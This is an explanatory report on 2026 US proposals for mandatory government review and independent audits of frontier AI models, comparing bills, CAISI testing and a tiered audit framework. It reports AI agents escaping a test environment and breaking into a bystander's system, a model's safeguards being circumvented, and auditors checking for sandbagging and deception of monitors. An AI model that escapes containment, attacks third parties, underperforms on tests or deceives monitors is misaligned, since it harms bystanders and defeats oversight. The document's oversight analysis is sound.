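# Mandatory Government Review and Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Models

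## What government review and third-party audits are

Government review and third-party audits are two ways for outsiders to check an AI company's most advanced models. In a government review, a state body examines a model before release. In a third-party audit, an independent body outside government examines a developer (the company that trains a model) against a stated standard. The audit may cover the developer's models, its safety claims or how it runs itself. As of early December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires either one. Several bills in Congress would, but their sponsors disagree about most of the details, including whether the examiner should be able to stop a release.

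### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to define the term for lawmakers. The white paper has two dozen contributors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its definition builds on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model counts as "frontier" if it could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control.

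The word "could" matters because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a rule that waited for proof of danger would start too late. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, but Anderljung and colleagues would leave such systems to more targeted rules. They also admit that their wording is too loose for a statute, and suggest training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a first filter. Legislators usually set the threshold by compute, cost or the developer's revenue.

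Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to the public or to a few chosen customers. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, often before release. A rule that applies only from release doesn't cover internal deployment. Anderljung and colleagues noticed this gap early. They pointed out that a thief can steal a model before launch, that staff and paid testers are already using it by then, and that a company might never sell a model if it can earn more from the inventions it produces.

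An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The examiner picks a behaviour, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and tries to get the model to produce it. If the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the examiner may have lacked the skill or the time. An evaluation is therefore one input to a review or an audit, and someone still has to judge what its result shows. An auditor could also do useful work without using the model, by checking whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

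Pre-approval, also called licensing or preclearance, is a rule that a developer may not release a model until a government body consents. It is different from government review, though many people use that term to mean pre-approval. A government can examine every new model without having power over any of them, or hold an emergency power to halt a model without ever examining one in advance.

### Who examines models today

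The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed CAISI in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports. It became CAISSI after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its current mandate as leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical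 weapons as examples, but not loss of human control over a model.

Some lawmakers want to make the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. METR is an independent nonprofit that also tests frontier models and is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can finish on their own.

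### Six choices inside "review or audit"

Supporting "review" or "audits" leaves most of the design undecided. A legislator still has at least six decisions to make, and can make most of them separately.

Reviews and audits differ in who conducts them: an intelligence agency, a civilian standards body, a private firm, or a nonprofit. They also differ in who selects and pays the examiner, though people confuse the two questions. A developer can hire a private auditor the way companies hire accountants, or an agency can assign the auditor and bill the developer. A government reviewer can be funded by taxes or by fees from the companies it reviews.

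Reviews and audits can examine the model or the company. Testing a model shows what it can do at the time of the test, but not whether the company guards it against theft, keeps a register of accidents or assesses the risks before starting a new training run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making practices of this kind conditions for a licence to develop frontier models. A regime that only tests models will miss a careless company whose models have so far been harmless.

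An examiner could assess a model before training, before internal deployment, before release, at each substantial update or once a year. Updates are difficult to review because developers make them all the time. Anderljung and colleagues want outside examiners to be able to assess a proposed change quickly, before the developer makes it.

What follows from a bad finding is where most of the political heat is. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a ladder:

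- If the assessment finds no severe risk, frontier regulation adds no restrictions.
- If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer releases the model but watches it closely for a period, perhaps 12 months, and takes care over who gets a copy of it.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases it with limits, such as identity checks on customers.
- If the risk is severe and nobody can reduce it with enough confidence, the developer keeps the model back and considers deleting it.

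A ladder like this can be company policy, a condition of an audit or an order from the state. If the state orders it, somebody also has to decide what happens when the reviewer is slow. Some proposals include a review deadline, after which the developer may release the model even if the reviewer hasn't finished.

The last choice is who sees the result. Publishing it lets outsiders check the examiner's work. But attackers can use a detailed account of how a model could help them, so Anderljung and colleagues accept either publication or a confidential report to a regulator.

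Anderljung and colleagues compare deployment licences to the approval of medicines, and third-party audits to the external audits that regulators require in finance. These two older regimes differ widely, and the table compares both with the testing that CAISI does now.

| | Drug approval (US) | Company accounts (US listed companies) | Voluntary model testing (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Government reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration | A private accounting firm | Government scientists, with help from other agencies |
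| Who selects and pays | The law fixes the examiner; applicants' fees and taxes pay for it | The company's board picks the firm and the company pays | The developer decides whether to take part; taxes pay |
| What | The drug, mostly through trials that its maker ran, and the factory | The company's books and financial controls | The model, often with its safeguards reduced |
| When | Before sale | Every year | Before release, sometimes again afterwards |
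| After a bad finding | The maker may not sell the drug | The auditor qualifies or withholds its opinion, and investors and regulators react | No legal consequence; the developer decides |
| Who sees the result | The agency sees the full file; the public sees reviews of approved drugs | Anyone can read the auditor's opinion | The agencies and the developer; publication is optional |

Drug reviewers mostly read evidence that the applicant produced, so government examination needn't include government testing. An accounting firm can't close a company down, but its audits are backed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can revoke a company's registration and so end public trading in its shares. Like drug approval, CAISI's testing uses government examiners, but no such power backs it.

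### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

Most of the current argument had already been made in 2023. That year, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, by analogy with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought licensing the systems of that time might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and they wanted licences only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They also wanted groundwork first, mainly better standards and tests and a regulator with enough expertise that the industry couldn't capture it.

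The same white paper separately proposed external scrutiny, with less hesitation. Auditors would need skill with current models, realistic access to them, and enough money and time, because a shallow audit gives false assurance. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI companies should commission third-party model audits and adversarial testing.

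The US government built something more modest than either, a testing program that depends on developers' agreement. In August 2024 the body that is now CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Trump administration later renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them.

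In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find thousands of critical software flaws, and declined to release it to the public. How exceptional the model was is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) notes that UK AISI found it the most capable model on cybersecurity tasks but not dramatically ahead on every evaluation, and that the security firm AISLE found open-source models could detect many of the same flaws. The NSA was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software. Anthropic alone decided to withhold the model from the public, and the US government had no legal authority to require a review of it.

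That seems to have moved people in Washington, though the evidence that Mythos was the cause is mostly timing. In May a former Trump adviser, Dean Ball, and a former Biden adviser, Ben Buchanan (who also advises Anthropic), jointly called on Congress to mandate third-party audits of developers' safety claims. By then the White House was discussing its own review process. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks for voluntary early access to new models and disclaims any licensing power. Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would instead have made checks compulsory and used private examiners. Independent verification organisations would have audited developers under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*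 (2026). The draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, lawmakers proposed a bill to give the government a shutdown power. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't published it, so outsiders couldn't check what developers had agreed to. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered embedded evaluators, who differ from both a review and a yearly audit in that they are outside examiners working inside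 the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Meanwhile, the Senate blocked a Republican bill that would have required developers to build in an emergency shutdown.

By November the main federal proposals were these, most of them in the survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026):

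- The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would make NSA review before release compulsory.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan, would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a testing process under NIST.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
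- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal safety agency exists.

CAISI was in some turmoil by this point. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported in August that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. This matters for any bill that would give CAISI more power.

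### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats plan bills that require independent testing of advanced systems, according to *Democrats plan to introduce numerous AI bills* (2026), in which the news agency UNN relayed a Reuters report.

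Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. Before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and he has since declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. On the current count, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if none of their own members defected. Getting a bill to Trump's desk would also be hard, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster.

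Republicans Obernolte and Lawler have put their names to binding rules, and a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has members from both parties. But the bipartisan bills may lose their bipartisan support. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to the changes. Every bill listed above also lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lawyers at WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), still expect a lot of federal legislative activity, and think a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed it up and give lawmakers room for more sweeping measures.

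## The case for mandatory government review before release

Supporters of mandatory review object mainly to how much the current system leaves to developers. Executive Order 14409 asks for up to 30 days of early access to a new model, but a developer can decline. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he cited Mythos as a case where a good actor had worked with the government unprompted, but he worried that the next company might not. He wanted to require developers to share dangerous models before release, but said the process "can't be bureaucratic".

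The Hugging Face breach in July strengthened this complaint. Ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders afterwards, and ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that they stressed OpenAI's week-long delay in noticing what its agents had done. They concluded that self-reporting and internal evaluations can't protect banks, infrastructure and public systems, and warned of irreversible harm. But they asked the House to pass transparency and oversight bills that committees had already approved, so not everyone who thinks self-reporting is inadequate wants the government to review models before release.

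### How the American AI Security Act would work

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026 and introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would first write regulations for "covered foundation models" together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk's account gives no compute or revenue threshold for coverage. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a threshold for a different scheme, which would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products.

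Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plans for deploying it. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes the access as full. The information probably matters almost as much as the access, because reviewers who know what the developer has already tried can test other things, and the deployment plans show who will get the model and with what restrictions.

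The NSA would then assess whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Both are mainly dangers of misuse by people with bad intentions. Loss of human control isn't on the list, and the July breach illustrates the gap. The NSA would presumably have noticed that OpenAI's agents were good at hacking, but the list wouldn't have required it to check whether they were inclined to leave a test environment and attack a bystander. The breach also happened during internal testing, so a review that begins when a developer wants to release a model would have come too late.

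The NSA would have 30 days for the review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out any recommendations before deploying the model, so they would be more than advice. How much they restrict the developer depends on what the NSA may recommend. A developer might need only days to make the model refuse a certain class of hacking request. But a recommendation to hold the model back until its safeguards are shown to work would in practice refuse permission to deploy it, and a bill that allows such recommendations is in effect a licensing law.

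If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Gottheimer presumably intends this rule to keep the process from becoming bureaucratic, but it is also the weakest part of the bill. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a similar clause in an OpenAI proposal. She objects that such a rule constrains developers least when the reviewer is most overloaded and so most likely to miss the deadline. She suggests that a missed deadline should instead trigger a time-limited extension. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill allows only one extension, and after 60 days the developer may release the model. A developer might also use up the time by answering questions slowly, unless the regulations start the review period only when the NSA has everything it asked for.

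### Weaker and stronger versions

The OpenAI proposal that Khan marked up would also make review compulsory, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. OpenAI published the proposal on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Khan thinks this amounts to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule. She grants that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, which she considers a legitimate aim. She thinks it is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones.

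In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed denying federal contracts to companies whose models failed a pre-release review. The group wanted CAISI to develop the requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. A company that doesn't care about government business would lose little by failing the review.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would place an evaluation program for advanced AI systems in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, but the bill sets no standard that a system must meet in the evaluation.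 The program would also study loss of control, which the American AI Security Act leaves out.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October under which NIST would write the standards, government and third-party testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide explains that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national-security expertise, while a third party might be well placed to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Cantwell's office hasn't settled on enforcement, so it's hard to say how strict the framework would be. It could matter more than most because Cantwell may chair the committee again now that Democrats have won the Senate.

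In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants models that fail review to stay off the market. He cares less about who does the review, and would accept either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government. He wants blocks on release to expire, and the government to be able to reverse them. He also wants staged releases that give new models to the defenders of critical infrastructure first.

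Sexton's best argument is that the White House already decides which models come out. On June 12, 2026, the government used its export-control powers to in effect suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, according to Sexton, but the government treated it very differently. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why. On this view, without a review law the government would still block models, but with no published criteria. I think this is a persuasive case for written rules but a weaker one for giving the same executive branch a larger role, and Sexton himself worries that future administrations could misuse the power.

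Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to regulate AI companies as well as their models. Under her National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework without bill text, Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal agency would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". The framework also includes union seats on boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, so a legislator could support the testing requirement but oppose the act.

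The newest proposals are stricter about release than Gottheimer's. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican) have a discussion draft with the same name as Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act. Their draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

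A defunct 2024 bill in Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

| Proposal | Who examines | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response |
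| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal reviewers, with CAISI developing the requirements | No government contracts |
| Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | No automatic bar; the penalty is for not taking part |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and third-party testers, plus auditors | Undecided |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA | The developer carries out recommendations before release, unless the NSA misses its deadline |
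| Third Way's memo | CAISI or licensed private auditors | No release |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Federal test facilities | No release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No release |

### The argument and its premises

Most of these proposals rest on some version of the following argument:

1. When a model does serious harm, much of the harm falls on people outside the company that built it.
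2. Some of that harm can't be undone.
3. Only the state holds the secrets needed to recognise certain dangers, and only the state has the authority to stop a release.
4. So the state should examine the most capable models before their release.

The harm clearly falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack will have had no say in the model's release. A company that pays for only part of the damage from an accident has too little reason to prevent it. But the same is true of a chemical plant, and the usual remedies include liability and compulsory insurance, neither of which requires anyone to examine the product in advance.

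The case for acting early is that some harms can't be undone. A court can award damages after a data breach, but after an engineered pandemic there may be nobody able to pay them. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's proposal, noting that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. It is less clear how much of the risk is irreversible. Sexton concedes that the catastrophic outcomes were still theoretical when he wrote in August, although the cyber capabilities were real. Victims can repair a lot of cyber damage, at a cost. A developer that hosts its model can also partly reverse a release by cutting off access, as the Fable 5 episode showed. The release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, because anyone can download and keep a copy. The argument is therefore strongest for biological weapons and open weights, and a law based on it could reasonably be stricter about those than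 about a hosted coding assistant.

The premise about secrets and authority combines two claims that support different conclusions. Only the state can forbid a release, but that doesn't mean it must examine the model itself. It can act on someone else's examination, as securities regulators do with a private accountant's report.

The government's access to secret knowledge is a stronger argument for mandatory review. OpenAI's own blueprint lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things that no private company can replicate. Khan accepts the list but points out that testing a frontier model also takes access to the model, up-to-date methods and people who have worked at the leading companies, all of which the government lacks. She adds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use secret knowledge in model testing don't yet exist in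 usable form. That knowledge is also relevant to only some of the dangers, if Cantwell's aide is right that outsiders may know more than the government about deceptive agents.

The three premises therefore support a compulsory, state-enforced check before release. They don't quite show that government staff should do the checking, except where the relevant knowledge is classified.

Khan argues, more practically, that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment may be faster to set up than a certified private industry and easier to keep independent. By contrast, the federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services it buys because there are too many for officials to check themselves. Khan allows that a mix of the two would be reasonable if the volume grows as model versions and internal deployments multiply. This seems to me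 a stronger argument for government examiners than the appeal to secrets, because it would hold even if every relevant fact were public, though it depends on the number of developers staying small.

### Why supporters think audits aren't enough

The alternative is to leave the examination to independent private auditors. Gottheimer says outside testers are useful to developers but can't replace government review because they lack security clearances and capacity. Critics add that auditors depend on their clients and can't stop a release. These objections are often raised together, but they need different evidence, and some of the problems are much easier to fix than others.

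**Clearances.** To judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon, an examiner has to know which steps in making the weapon are difficult, and some of that knowledge is classified. Sexton, whose objection is milder than Gottheimer's, says private auditors would find access more cumbersome than an agency would. That seems right, since defence contractors' employees routinely hold clearances and the government could clear auditors too. Gottheimer's stronger claim needs evidence that classified knowledge changes verdicts. The cleanest test would be to give the same model to a cleared team and an uncleared one and see whether the cleared team finds dangers that the other missed. NIST describes CAISI's evaluations as unclassified, which suggests that testers can do at least some of this work without classified knowledge.

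Khan agrees with Gottheimer that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI. But this only favours government review if the government has more capacity than third-party auditors or could build it faster, and Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. Supporters would need to count the qualified people in government and at third-party auditors, compare those numbers with the models and major updates due each year, and show who could hire faster. The NSA is far larger than CAISI, but it may not have many staff who can test a frontier model.

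**Dependence on clients.** An auditor whom the developer hires and pays has a reason not to upset the developer. Sexton warns that badly designed private auditors could become rubber stamps, and Khan names two standard remedies, rotating the auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Evidence for the objection would be a pattern of auditors losing work after harsh reports, or of client-paid auditors passing models that assigned auditors fail. Even if supporters found such a pattern, it would show only that developers shouldn't choose their auditors, not that the auditors should be civil servants, who have conflicts of their own. Khan thinks CAISI will have to hire from the companies it tests, which makes a revolving door nearly unavoidable, and government reviewers also answer to politicians.

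**No power to stop a release.** The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, leaves suspension to the Commerce Secretary. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone, auditor or official, to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. That's a fair criticism of the bill, but Congress could answer it by requiring an auditor's certificate before release. A government examiner can also lack the power to stop a release, as CAISI would under OpenAI's blueprint. To extend the objection to audits in general, supporters of government review would need cases where a developer released a model despite a bad outside report, and where customers, insurers and regulators didn't make it change course.

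Security clearances are supporters' best reason for wanting government examiners, but they matter for only part of the work. The objections about money and power are mostly objections to particular bills. Capacity could favor government examiners or not, depending on whom Congress funds.

### The comparison with drug approval

Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, all of which he says the United States regulates before they reach the public. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar comparison when she endorsed Jayapal's charters. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator mostly tests and orders recalls afterwards. Medicines fit much better, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must judge a new drug safe and effective before anyone can sell it.

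The case for review before release is in one respect stronger for AI than for drugs. A drug's risks fall mostly on the patients who take it, usually on a doctor's advice, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk and may not know which model the attacker used.

The comparison with drug approval starts to fail once the product is on sale. An approved drug keeps the same molecule, and the agency has procedures for changes in how it is made. A developer may retrain its model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and users can find ways around the safeguards that nobody knew about during the review, as someone did with Fable 5. Reviewing models repeatedly would be more like inspecting restaurants than approving drugs. The American AI Security Act requires a new review after a "substantial" modification, but "substantial" is hard to define because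 many small updates can add up to a large change. In its blueprint, OpenAI also calls for clear thresholds for repeat evaluations, and Sexton wants evaluation to continue after release.

Drug regulators also have a settled method. The maker gives the drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, and can agree with the agency beforehand on what result would count as success. Model testing has nothing comparable. Khan writes that loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of AI) and even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. Without such methods, a reviewer can't easily show that a refusal was fair or that an approved model was safe. Agreeing on terms may take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was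 still not settled.

Regulators weigh a drug's side effects against its purpose, so they accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that they would never accept from a headache pill. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and the skill that lets it repair a flaw in a hospital's software may also let it exploit one. The FDA's main question, whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients, therefore has no obvious counterpart for frontier models.

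Review could also be too slow. Developers release frontier models every few months, but Sexton warns that an agency like the FDA can take years to act, or even decades under badly drafted rules. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. With that kind of delay, competitors would overtake a developer's model before it was approved.

The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act responds to this, but the sponsors made it fast by giving up much of what makes drug approval strict. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and by then the maker has usually spent years on trials. The NSA would have two months at most, with no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial to review. A model would also go on sale if the NSA missed its deadline, whereas a drug stays off the market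 until the FDA decides, even if the agency misses its target.

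## The case for mandatory independent audits

A reviewer can learn a fair amount about one model in 30 or 60 days, but the review ends when the model is released. Supporters of audits think much of the danger lies in what the company does the rest of the time: how it runs its tests, who can access its models, and whether anyone there can stop a launch. They want Congress to require checks of these practices by outside experts, mostly from the private sector.

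*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with nearly 50 authors, presents the most detailed plan. Auditors would use information that the company doesn't publish to check its claims, systems and practices. The paper argues that private experts should do this work, but several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that already test models and could expect some of the new business.

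### How an audit would run

Suppose a developer publicly claims that its newest model can't help an amateur break into a company's network, and that it never releases a model until its safety team has approved it.

The auditor and the developer first settle the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or sabotage of the company's systems, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. When they compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, it covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier systems or did little harm.

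Audits also need a standard, which can be the developer's own safety policy, the law, or good industry practice. The choice largely determines how hard the audit is to pass. For example, a company audited against its own policy can pass easily if that policy promises little.

The paper argues that audits should cover the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge its developer. A flagship chatbot may have excellent safeguards while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. The developer may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the test. It may also protect its public service well but its training servers badly, in which case a thief can copy the model without its safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. Computing records can reveal a large training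 run that the developer didn't mention.

This is the clearest difference from the American AI Security Act. Before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor with a company-wide scope could have inspected OpenAI's test environment, but might not have spotted the weakness.

The auditor also needs access, which at a minimum means being able to query the model freely. A serious audit also requires versions of the model without safeguards, internal test results, decision records and time with staff. If the developer refuses a request without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

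To check the claim about amateurs, the auditor runs hacking tests that the developer hasn't seen and has skilled people try to coax the model into helping. The auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the results are the same and whether the developer reported only the favorable ones. Because a model may perform worse on a test than it could, the auditor looks for signs of this, which testers call sandbagging. The auditor can also compare statistical signatures in the outputs to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

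To check the claim about the safety team, the auditor has to read release checklists and records of internal objections, then interview staff in safety, security, policy and product to find out how decisions are made in practice. If the log shows that the safety team approved a model two days after its launch, the claim is false, even if the model turns out to be safe.

The auditor then writes a report that gives the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The developer may correct factual errors but shouldn't influence the conclusions. The full report goes to the developer's board and sometimes to a regulator, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

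After that, the auditor keeps checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest an in-depth governance review once or twice a year, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of anything that changes daily. An audit opinion should lapse when one of its assumptions stops being true.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit opinion that took three weeks shouldn't carry the same weight as one that took three years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much the auditor saw and how much they accepted without checking.

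| Level | Length of work | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, in several versions and with filters off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
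| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents, past incidents, samples of logs and training data; staff across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, without a break | The full internals of every model; training data and computing records; any decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
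| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That's useful, but it doesn't show that the system can't. Some professions wouldn't call this level of review an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of AAL-1.

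An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor might report that they reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying.

At AAL-3, the auditor no longer assumes the developer is honest, and someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. The paper says a very suspicious outsider still wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were extreme, so AAL-4 is designed for that outsider. Its methods draw on arms-control verification and include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering and paying bounties to whistleblowers. The paper gives checking an agreement between the United States and China as an example of its use, and says governments would probably have to take part.

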